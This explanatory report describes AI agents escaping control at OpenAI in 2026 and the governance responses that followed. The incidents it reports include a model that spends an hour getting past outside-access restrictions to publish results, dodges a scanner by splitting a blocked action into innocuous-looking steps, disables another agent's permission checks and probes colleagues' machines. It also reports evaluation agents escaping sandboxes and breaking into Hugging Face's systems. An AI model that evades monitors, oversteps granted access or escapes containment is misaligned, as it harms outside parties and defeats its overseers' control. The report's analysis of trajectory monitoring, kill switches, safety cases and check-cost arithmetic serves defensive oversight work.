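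But Terkowitz also expects AI to be "at the center of software engineering practice" and urges engineers who have not adopted it to start as soon as possible. Managers can still use the adoption figures, and the memo encourages them to look at the heaviest and lightest users on their teams. If engineers adopt AI as Amazon wants, almost every change will soon be AI-assisted, and a rule for AI-assisted changes will cover nearly everything they do.

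## OpenAI's internal agents: risk judged by capability, tools and duration

OpenAI decides which internal uses of AI to restrict and monitor according to how capable the model is, whether it has tools and how long it works alone. A rule that applied to every use of AI would cover almost everything at the company, which develops AI agents and also uses them in its own research. OpenAI changed its internal rules several times in 2026, usually after a model had got around its restrictions.

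### A model that kept trying

In about May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. The company had designed the model to work by itself for very long periods. OpenAI allowed limited internal use under monitoring, then paused access after the model behaved in ways that the company's tests had not revealed.

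Earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they ran into a restriction. This one often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside its sandbox. In one example OpenAI published in July, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a significant improvement. Its instructions were to post the results only to Slack. But the contest's instructions were to submit entries publicly on GitHub, and the model followed those. It spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions on outside access, then published the result.

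OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other entrants had already seen the method, and a series of later record-breaking entries cited it. The damage was slight because the behaviour exposed only a training trick. If it had exposed a customer's data, the leak would have been serious, and closing the submission would have done just as little to undo it.

The example looks more like an overeager action than a hostile one, since the model was trying to finish the task and had conflicting instructions. What was new was the persistence, which makes duration a risk factor in its own right. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a gap in its sandbox during any hour of trying. In a one-hour task, that chance is 0.1%. Over a week of continuous work it is 1 − 0.999¹⁶⁸, or about 15%, with the same model and the same sandbox. (The real chance would not stay constant, because an agent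 can learn from its failed attempts.)

### Why approving single actions was not enough

Most controls on agents, including Claude Code's auto mode, block or approve one action at a time. OpenAI found that a long-running model could defeat this kind of control. In another of its examples, the model tried to obtain other systems' successful solutions to the problem it was working on, although they were private. An automatic scanner blocked the attempt, but the model then got past it with a series of steps that could each look acceptable alone.

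When a check blocks an action, the agent learns something about what the check detects. An agent that works for days, unlike one that gives up after a refusal, can use that information to try variations until one gets through. The check judges each action without considering the earlier ones. OpenAI therefore wants its safeguards to assess "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?" as well as whether each action is allowed.

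OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering their instructions over long tasks, so a limit set in the first hour could have less effect by the second day. It trained the model to remember better, and reports that the model then stayed within its limits for longer.

### What trajectory monitoring adds

OpenAI built a monitor that reads the whole trajectory as it develops and checks for signs that the model is getting around a user's limit or a safety boundary. If it finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and stops the work or lets it continue. OpenAI also made it easier for users to inspect long sessions and see when the monitor intervened.

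This helps because the monitor can connect steps that are far apart. An unusual bit of text processing becomes suspicious when it follows a blocked request. In the case of the private solutions, the model had also told the user, and written in its reasoning, that it was trying to avoid the scanner, so a monitor that read those comments would hardly have needed to interpret the commands.

Anthropic made the opposite choice and hid the agent's explanations from auto mode's classifier, which loses evidence about intent as a result. OpenAI's monitor depends partly on models continuing to write down what they are doing. If OpenAI penalised a model during training whenever the monitor found a bad intention in its reasoning, the model might learn to leave the intention out. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists avoiding that incentive as one of the company's aims.

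Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. In one, the model started a second coding agent with its permission checks turned off, which the job did not require. In another, without a good reason, it explored other machines and tried to enter some that belonged to colleagues.

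The remaining example is harder to call minor. The model's commands had stopped responding, so it issued one that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop on that machine. The command timed out before it took effect. The same command could cause an outage on a busy production server, so OpenAI seems to have based the severity rating on what actually happened, or on how little was at stake on that machine.

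The replays are encouraging but weak evidence that the safeguards work. OpenAI published no numbers, and it tested the safeguards on the incidents that had prompted it to build them. Apollo Research's test of auto mode was stricter in this respect because it included attacks that Anthropic had never seen. A replayed model may also act differently the second time, so some of the improvement could be due to chance.

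OpenAI restored limited access and wrote on 20 July that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. It deliberately set the monitor to be cautious at first, then adjusted it to interrupt less often.

### The Hugging Face incident

By then a much more serious incident had already begun in another part of the company. OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, and had reduced their safeguards so that refusals would not hide what they could do. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to target that company.

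Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, reported that thousands of agents escaped the sandbox and hundreds took part in the attack on Hugging Face. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release and that was roughly the size of its GPT-5.6 Sol. An internal service that the agents were using failed on 4 July, and OpenAI began treating this as a security incident the next day. Kahn writes that the company discovered the attack on 20 July. If both dates are right, OpenAI knew about a security problem for two weeks before it knew that another company was a victim.

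OpenAI later called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. It has since acknowledged dozens of other cases in which agents being tested took unauthorised actions on the internet, some affecting government websites in the United States and Australia.

The company's immediate response was to restrict runs based on the tools they could use. In its research clusters, it stopped runs of frontier models (its most capable models) that could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then decided which types of work could safely resume.

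### Astra and the "Critical" threshold

OpenAI had early evidence that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might reach "Critical", the top level for cyber capability in the company's *Preparedness Framework*. A model at the next level down, "High", needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. A "Critical" model also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never intends to release it.

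The difference makes sense because a sufficiently capable model can do damage from inside the laboratory, as the Hugging Face incident had just shown with a model that was not for release. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models* (2026) describes a model at the Critical level as one that can carry out an entirely new attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal and no human guidance.

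OpenAI concluded on 7 August that Astra might be at that level, and announced its new rules on 18 August. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI told reporters that the rules were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had underlined the urgency. This claim is probably fair for the rules that apply only to Astra, which OpenAI says was not involved in the attack. It is less convincing for the wider monitoring rules, because the models that attacked Hugging Face had been running in an evaluation, and the earlier monitoring had not focused on evaluations.

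### Which work OpenAI monitored before and after

The rules distinguish between several kinds of work. Inference means running a model to produce output. Reinforcement learning is training in which the model attempts tasks and is scored on the results, so it also involves a lot of inference, often with tools. An evaluation tests what the model can do or how it behaves.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the earlier and later criteria:

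| Rule | Models | Work covered | With or without tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | Frontier models | Mainly internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning runs | Did not cover all training and inference with tools |
| New general rule | Sol capability or higher | All reinforcement learning and all evaluations | With tools |
| Additional rule after 7 August | Astra | All inference, including outside training and evaluations | With tools |

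The earlier rule focused on staff use and large training runs, which OpenAI judged riskiest because they could combine a strong model with tools, sensitive systems and network access. A cybersecurity evaluation can combine all of these too, and in July one did, with reduced safeguards. The new general rule is simpler. It depends on whether the model is at least as capable as Sol and whether it has tools, rather than on the type of work.

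Neither August rule required monitoring of a model without tools. This is a reasonable way to save effort because such a model can produce only text, which somebody else has to act on. The general rule also left out ordinary inference by a Sol-level model with tools, although OpenAI was already monitoring its internal coding agents and long-running sessions.

The criterion is simple to apply, but a model's capability can be uncertain. OpenAI had only preliminary evidence about Astra, and applied the stricter rule because the model might be at the Critical level. Increasing monitoring when in doubt seems right if the alternative is to wait until an attack proves the model is that capable.

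### From an alert to a pause

The August monitoring system works in stages. Small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token (the short piece of text a model produces at each step) and pass the few suspicious cases to automated investigators. These use more computing power to examine the tool calls, any available reasoning and the full sequence of activity. The system looks for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

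OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags a concern. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams at once. They then have 30 minutes to show conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The duty to pause matters more than the exact number of minutes. The August rule requires a pause when a researcher is unsure about an alert. Without that requirement, the researcher would have a strong incentive to let an expensive training run continue while someone investigates.

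The two periods together could still allow an hour between the first sign of trouble and the pause. That may be soon enough to stop an agent slowly working its way out of a sandbox, but it would be far too slow to stop a deletion like the one at PocketOS. Trajectory monitoring therefore can't replace permissions that block the worst single actions, or checks before such actions are carried out.

OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference it covers, though the figure varies widely by type of work. An ordinary company could use another model to review its agents' trajectories, but it usually can't copy the token-level classifiers, because customers of a closed model have no access to its internal activity.

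### What stayed suspended in August

The first pause began in late July and lasted two weeks. It covered reinforcement learning on the latest models OpenAI intended to deploy. When the company announced the pause on 18 August, that training had resumed, but other work had not.

OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company first wanted to carry out smaller runs and evaluations to test its safeguards and gather more evidence that the model would behave as intended. A significant number of Astra's workloads were also suspended until engineers could move them to more secure environments, starting with safety and alignment research. Some training and evaluation already met the new requirements.

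These environments had stronger sandboxes for any code a model wrote. OpenAI also added controls so that breaking through one of them would not, by itself, give an agent access to the internet. It required the strictest version for Astra, models specialised in cybersecurity and all other cyber-related work.

### The second pause

On 20 September, an agent again got outside its restricted environment. It was training on a task that involved searching for information. Its internet traffic was supposed to go to a stored copy of the web, but a gap in the network restrictions let it send questions to a public chatbot.

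The harm appears to have been small, but OpenAI stopped the run. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company as saying it also paused all other training, evaluation and inference with tools for its most capable models, with "tool-use" defined broadly. The pause would last until OpenAI had confirmed the gap was closed and tested the system further with simulated attacks. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

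OpenAI's safety case for this work assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false, but the monitoring system detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later.

Stopping the agent took much longer. 日本時事新聞 reports that the run ended two and a half hours later, well beyond the 30 minutes the August rule allowed for dismissing a serious alert. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports in its headline that the "kill switch failed", which may explain part of the delay. The safety case, as OpenAI summarised it, covered containment and detection, but detecting a problem is of limited use if nobody can stop the agent.

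Kahn also reported that Transluce, an independent AI research group, had evidence that an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not responded to questions about it when the article appeared.

### The rules by November

OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. They work with a stored version of the web instead, according to *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026). The September run was already supposed to work this way, so the more important change was probably that OpenAI added blocks in two independent layers. One mistake in the network settings should no longer be enough to let an agent out.

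OpenAI also built a central switch for stopping or pausing jobs. Its *Control Room*, published in November, describes a system connected to every research inference workload. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of someone's decision to stop or pause it. It works even if the researcher did not write a stop function into the program, and if Control Room fails, the models stop too.

The 35 seconds are counted from the decision, not from the first suspicious action. If people spent most of the two and a half hours in September deciding, a faster switch would have changed little. OpenAI has automated the response in the clearest case. When monitoring detects that a model in research has reached the internet, the system stops the work and calls the security team.

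These rules form part of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which the company published on 18 November. It divides a model's life into stages, and a model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next one. The review looks at both the model and its safeguards. 日本時事新聞's summary of the stages comes down to this:

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment with no live internet | Containment and monitoring |
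| Staff use | The internet, Slack, OpenAI's source code and internal infrastructure | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| Public release | Whatever customers connect it to | Alignment, classifiers and investigation afterwards |

Alignment here means training the model to behave as its developers intend. OpenAI does not yet rely on it alone during research, because the model has not finished its safety training. Research can also involve unusually large groups of agents, such as OpenAI's example of 10,000 working on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. With that many agents, one may escape even if each is very unlikely to.

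The review before staff use is the most useful part of this scheme for other organisations. Internal use of an agent can be more dangerous than a public launch, because the model gains access to the company's code, messages and servers all at once. OpenAI calls the move to internal use a major change in risk, although companies often treat it as a safe trial before launch. Before allowing staff to use a model, OpenAI tests whether it evades restrictions and how easy it is to monitor. OpenAI also replays records of real coding sessions to see how the new model would behave in them.

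After the move, OpenAI monitors all inference by frontier models in staff use, as it does in research. It pays particular attention to data leaving the company, and by default it requires staff who use its coding agent, Codex, to have an automatic check on risky actions. Monitoring all inference has largely replaced the August criteria, which distinguished between training, evaluation and other inference.

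OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because AI systems are harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants. OpenAI says it will stop training or hold back a release if the evidence falls short, but OpenAI itself decides how much evidence is enough.

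### Whether the limits came too late

Most of these changes followed an incident. The long-running model's behaviour led to trajectory monitoring, the Hugging Face attack led to monitoring of all evaluations with tools, and the September escape led to the extra network blocks. The main exception is the stricter rule for Astra, which OpenAI adopted because of what the model might be able to do.

OpenAI's defence is that some failures appear only in use, because no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour and test conditions never quite match real work. It therefore argues that it is better to give a few people access under close monitoring, pause when something goes wrong and turn the failure into a new test. The case of the long-running model supports this argument. The model's persistence showed up over hours of work, so tests designed for shorter tasks could easily miss it, and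 OpenAI discovered the problem before expanding access.

The argument applies much less well to the Hugging Face incident, which happened during an evaluation of offensive skills with reduced safeguards, so OpenAI had good reason to expect hacking attempts. The incident also harmed an outside company that had not agreed to take part, and a limited trial is a good way to learn only if its failures are contained.

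Critics argued in July, Fortune reported, that the attack could mean an OpenAI model had reached the Critical level, at which the company had promised to "halt further development". If so, OpenAI should have stopped before it reached its conclusion about Astra. The company is in a poor position to rely on a narrow reading of its own threshold after finding its agents inside someone else's network, though it is debatable whether Hugging Face counts as a well-defended target, and the evaluation itself gave the agents some direction.

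The promise was also weaker than it sounds, because development may resume once OpenAI has "specified" safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, and specifying a safeguard is easier than showing that it works. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, the company's leadership can reject the recommendation, and a board committee provides oversight. The EU AI Act requires frontier developers to have a policy of this kind, but OpenAI's commitment to halt is voluntary. Its leaders have to weigh the danger against delaying their own product.

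Even so, OpenAI did pause. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, considered the pause a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access during tests, after the company accidentally left them connected to the internet.

The timing counts most strongly against OpenAI. It had restored access to the long-running model several weeks before 20 July, so it must have learned by about the end of June that a persistent model would look for ways out of a sandbox. It built a monitor for that model's sessions but did not yet require monitoring for every evaluation with tools. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May, had a similar gap. Its process for assessing the most serious risks covered externally deployed models, but internal ones only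 in some cases.

The criticism of the September pause is weaker. Kahn concluded that the August improvements were insufficient, and the network restrictions plainly were. But monitoring caught the agent within minutes, and OpenAI stopped its most valuable training for 11 days over what seems to have been a few questions to a chatbot. It responded to what the gap in the restrictions would have allowed, without waiting for a worse incident.

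A developer could avoid some of these late corrections by monitoring all of a new model's tool use from the first training run onward, then exempting particular kinds of work as evidence accumulates that they are safe. OpenAI ended up close to this in November. If its 20% estimate is right, doing so from the start would have required about a fifth more inference compute for the work it had left unmonitored. That is expensive at OpenAI's scale, but probably cheaper than suspending its largest training run.

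## Justifying where the line is drawn

OpenAI prepares safety cases for its frontier training, but most decisions about AI tools need a much shorter justification. A company that lets a coding agent work on its systems can usually fit its reasons on one page. That page should cover how much harm the company accepts, what evidence supports the decision, who made it, who may grant exceptions, and what would lead the company to reconsider it.

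Take the warehouse agent from the ARC example, which can run migrations that permanently delete stock records. Here are two ways to write the justification, with invented details:

| Part | Too vague to use | Specific enough to check |
|---|---|---|
| Harm accepted | "The risk is low" | One failed deployment a month, reversed within 30 minutes; no permanent loss of stock records |
| Evidence | "It did well in testing" | 400 deployments on a copy of the system: three failed, engineers reversed all three, and no records were lost |
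| Decision | "Management agreed" | The head of operations, after the security lead checked the evidence |
| Exceptions | "In special circumstances" | The operations manager on duty may allow one named migration, within two hours, after someone has copied the data |
| Review | "Regularly" | A new model, a new permission, any lost record, or six months |

Nobody could show that the vague version was wrong. The specific version also reveals a weakness in the company's evidence. The 400 trial deployments provide a fair amount of evidence about failed deployments but little about lost records. Even with no losses in 400 attempts, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 130. The company therefore needs something firmer than good test results, such as a lock on migrations, to keep its promise about stock records.

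### How much harm to accept

NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework defines risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk in order to achieve its objectives. NIST does not set a level of tolerance, which it expects to differ between organisations and uses and to change over time. It warns that trying to eliminate risk entirely can be counterproductive, because no organisation can prevent every failure. An organisation should instead document the residual risk, which is what remains after its safeguards.

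The organisation still has to decide where to draw the line, and *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) recommends doing so in advance. The memo came out of a meeting of experts convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. A risk tier is a category based on expected harm, and each tier has its own required safeguards. In one illustration, an 85% chance of a fairly insignificant harm is acceptable but a 95% chance is not, while for a serious harm a 1% chance is acceptable but a 5% chance is not. The memo is about developers of the most advanced models, but an employer can use the same method. The main benefit is that the organisation commits itself before it has a finished product it badly wants to use.

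Because the estimates will be imprecise, Caputo and colleagues add a safety buffer. Suppose the warehouse company accepts a 1% chance per year of losing its stock records, and its estimate could be wrong by a factor of three. It should then treat any estimate above about 0.33% as over the limit. The buffer can shrink as measurement improves, but it should be larger for more serious harms.

When estimates are too uncertain for this to work, the memo's fallback is to describe representative scenarios and rank them. The warehouse company might not know how likely its agent is to corrupt the stock records, but it can still decide that it could tolerate an hour of corrupted records but not a week.

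### Who decides and who can make exceptions

The team that wants the agent should not be the only one judging the evidence. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), from the European Commission's digital policy department, analyses how the EU's code for general-purpose AI models divides this work. Providers have to allocate four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. A small company cannot create four posts, but it can at least have someone other than the risk's owner confirm that the safeguards work.

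Who would suffer the harm also matters. Caputo and colleagues argue that governments and public deliberation should settle how much risk society accepts from advanced AI, because competition tempts companies to cut corners. A milder version of this argument applies to employers. The warehouse company is entitled to risk its own engineers' time, but has much less right to risk its customers' orders.

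An exception allows something the rule forbids without changing the rule. It should name the action, expire soon, and come from someone who will be accountable for any damage, which is usually not the engineer rushing to finish the work. The company should also count its exceptions. If it grants one every week, the rule is probably too strict or people have stopped taking it seriously. A few limits should have no exceptions, such as the administrator's deny rules in Claude Code.

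A company can also rewrite the rule, which has more effect than any single exception. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a dispute over Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its policy on catastrophic risks. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, objected that the third version dropped unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company could not provide enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the changes as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is a fair reason in a field that changes this quickly, but outsiders cannot rely much on a commitment that a company can drop once it becomes hard to keep. Changing a rule should therefore require a published reason and more senior approval than making an exception.

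### What should trigger a review

Singapore's guidance lists changes to the agent that should prompt a new assessment. Caputo and colleagues add changes outside it. A skilled new attacker, or a new technique for getting past a model's safeguards, can make an unchanged system more dangerous. New software around an old model can also give it abilities that its original tests did not cover.

Incidents can also trigger a reassessment. In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of its models tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions as "very low". In August it raised the rating to "low", citing cybersecurity incidents involving its models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Revising the rating was the right response, but the labels don't show whether the estimated risk doubled or rose fiftyfold.

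### A cost test for checks

For ordinary losses, an organisation can work out roughly whether a check is worth having. It pays if

p × L × (1 − m) > c + f × k

On the left, p is the chance that an action is harmful, L is the loss it would cause and m is the miss rate. Multiplied together as shown, they give the average loss that the check prevents per action. On the right, c is the cost of checking one action, f is the false-block rate and k is the cost of a false block, such as the time someone spends sorting it out. (Strictly, f applies only to harmless actions, but nearly all actions are harmless.)

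The example below uses the error rates Anthropic reported for auto mode, m = 17% and f = 0.4%. The other inputs are invented: p = 1 in 50,000, c = $0.01, k = $2, and a loss of either $200,000 or $50.

| Per action | Live database | File on a laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the action is harmful (L) | $200,000 | $50 |
| Expected loss with no check | $4.00 | $0.001 |
| Expected loss the check prevents | $3.32 | $0.00083 |
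| Cost of the check and its false blocks | $0.018 | $0.018 |

The check saves about 184 times what it costs on the database, but costs about 22 times what it saves on the laptop. With these figures, it breaks even when the loss at stake is roughly $1,080.

Over 50,000 actions, the check causes about 200 false blocks. On average only one of those actions is harmful, so the company gets at most one real catch. An engineer who has dealt with 200 pointless interruptions will probably conclude that the check is useless, which is true on the laptop. On the database, however, the company has spent $900 to prevent an expected loss of $166,000. Judging a check therefore requires considering the size of the loss as well as the ratio of false alarms to catches.

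The answer for the database is fairly robust. At the 67% miss rate and 42% false-block rate that Yang and colleagues measured on vague requests, the check prevents $1.32 in losses per action and costs $0.85. It is still worth running at those rates, but it would not be if a false block cost more than about $3.10.

The same arithmetic can help decide whether to add a second check. After the classifier, the expected loss for the database is still $0.68 per action. Anthropic's testers caught about 5% of what auto mode missed, and a reviewer who did no better would save the company another 3.5 cents per action. If approval takes 30 seconds and the reviewer's time costs $60 an hour (both figures are invented), each approval costs 50 cents. The company would do better to reserve human review for a small number of actions with a much higher p or L.

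### What the cost test leaves out

The test uses averages, so it treats one loss of $200,000 as equal to 4,000 losses of $50, even if only the large one would bankrupt the organisation. Some losses, such as a leaked medical history or an injury, also have no sensible price. For irreversible harm, the organisation should decide whether it could bear the loss before asking how likely it is.

L also tends to include only what the organisation itself would lose. The PocketOS outage, for example, hurt its customers' businesses too. A company that leaves out such losses will spend too little on protection if it follows the test. They are easy to add to the calculation, but the people affected may reasonably want more than to have someone else count their losses.

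Many copies of an agent can also fail together. Suppose a supplier runs 100 agents, each on a different customer's database. A different database might fail each month for a little over eight years, or nothing might go wrong for that long until a model update makes all 100 fail in one afternoon. The average failure rate is the same, but the supplier's engineers could handle one failure a month and would be overwhelmed by 100 at once. When agents fail together, the check offers less protection than one would expect from its miss rate, because a classifier that misreads one agent's command will probably misread the same command from the other 99.

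The most serious problem is that nobody may know p. After n actions with no harmful one, p could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, if the actions are independent), so a clean record helps only if it is long enough. On the laptop, the check is worthwhile if p is above 1 in 2,300, so about 7,000 clean actions are enough to justify dropping it. On the database, the check is worthwhile if p is above about 1 in 9.2 million. The company would need nearly 28 million clean actions to show that it could safely remove that check, and few companies will ever have that many. It can therefore keep the check without knowing p precisely.

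### When a fixed ban is better

A ban that the agent cannot get around stops every harmful action, but it also loses the value of every harmless one. In the database example, the classifier still lets through an expected loss of 68 cents per action and costs nearly 2 cents to run. A ban would save both amounts, so it is better than the classifier only if the action is worth less than about 70 cents to the company. If the possible loss were $20 million, the ban would be better for any action worth less than about $68.

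There is a good case for denying AI tools powers that are dangerous and seldom useful, such as permission to delete an entire live database. Removing that permission blocks almost no useful work, and nobody has to judge each request.

A fixed rule is also better when the people applying a flexible one have a reason to reach a convenient answer. Caputo and colleagues contrast two ways to regulate advanced AI. A regulator can set a risk budget and let companies choose the cheapest safeguards that keep them within it, or it can require particular safeguards whatever they cost. The budget encourages companies to find cheaper and better safeguards, but fixed requirements may work better while the science is immature or if the regulator does not trust companies to balance cost against risk. For example, the memo suggests that protecting a model's weights from theft may be worth requiring at any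 cost.

In some cases, no available safeguard is good enough. NIST holds that when a risk is unacceptable, such as a catastrophic one, development and deployment should stop safely until someone can manage it. Caputo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about very capable systems whose safeguards attackers can remove.

A ban prevents useful work, which is easy to forget because nobody sees work that did not happen. Caputo and colleagues would eventually weigh benefits against risks, but they recommend concentrating on harm until researchers can measure both better. An ordinary company has less reason to wait before weighing benefits, since it can often estimate how many hours an agent saves. It should also set review dates for its bans, because an agent that was too unreliable to deploy code last year may be reliable enough now.

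### METR's review of a "low" risk rating

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is a much longer justification, at 186 pages, and an outside group has examined it. Anthropic breaks its argument about misaligned models into claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (roughly, the ability to do harm without anyone noticing), that known misalignment would do little harm, and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic also argues that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if some of these claims were wrong, and it considers irreversible threats separately from reversible ones. Separating the claims lets readers see which ones support the conclusion.

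Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had been low as of July, but they agreed with Anthropic on this mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

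The doubt about detection is serious because a reassuring result means little if the methods would have produced it anyway. Suppose a reader starts with a 20% suspicion that the risk is high. If the company's methods would notice a high risk nine times out of ten, a result of "low" should reduce that suspicion to about 2%. If they would notice it only one time in five, the suspicion should fall only to about 17%. (These figures are invented, and assume that the methods never raise a false alarm.)

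Jurkovic and colleagues describe METR's review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither. The reviewers made small changes after hearing from the company but did not change any conclusions.

Anthropic does not appear to have published a direct reply to the criticism. It had already conceded part of it in its report, which listed as limitations that the models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believed, that capabilities might change suddenly with scale, and that models might recognise tests more often than it thought. Anthropic has also given METR better access. In its October announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, it said that six METR staff would have access similar to employees' and that Anthropic could not veto their reports.

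### Why such justifications expire

If a model is safe mainly because it is not capable enough to do much harm, the same argument applies to weaker models but may not apply to the next one.

METR had accepted an argument of this kind before. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February claim that Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model posed very little risk of catastrophe from automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with too few respondents and too little detail in its questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the report. It agreed because of later evidence that the model could not do such work in important fields.

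The equivalent claim in the August report lasted less than three months. Anthropic's threshold for concern was AI progress at twice the pace it had before AI began to speed it up. In August the company concluded that it had not reached that threshold, though it was less confident than before. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based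 on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

It may also become harder to notice when a justification no longer holds. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities they test in public models are becoming stronger and harder to measure.

A company that doesn't train models can run into the same problem. Suppose it lets a coding agent work unsupervised because the agent is not good enough to find credentials in unrelated files. The supplier then releases a better model, the company's software switches to it automatically, and the reason no longer holds. The justification should name the ability that the agent is assumed to lack. Someone should test each new model for that ability before it gets the old model's permissions, and the permission to run unsupervised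 should lapse if nobody has.

"The agent's credential cannot delete the database" is a more durable reason because it does not depend on the agent being incompetent. The restriction still needs testing with stronger models, since OpenAI's agents found gaps in restrictions that their developers had trusted.

### Evidence that outsiders can check

METR's verdict helps outsiders only as far as they can see the reasons for it. In the November assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. That is a legitimate concern, and METR could still publish its main conclusions. But much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on the points where another expert might disagree.

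Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) of METR argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is premature to talk of verifying AI companies' safety claims. Researchers have no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and the companies' claims are too imprecise to confirm or refute. Cotra would rather have evaluators investigate open questions and publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. Other developers could then copy safeguards that work, and scientists outside the industry could reach their own conclusions. Companies would also find it harder to get away with choosing a friendly evaluator, because readers could judge the quality of the investigation.

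Most employers have no reason to publish their test results, but they can keep them with the justification. The warehouse company would keep the logs of all 400 trial deployments, including the three that failed. Then, if a new head of operations inherits the decision or a customer asks why an agent has access to the stock records, someone can check whether the original reasons still hold.
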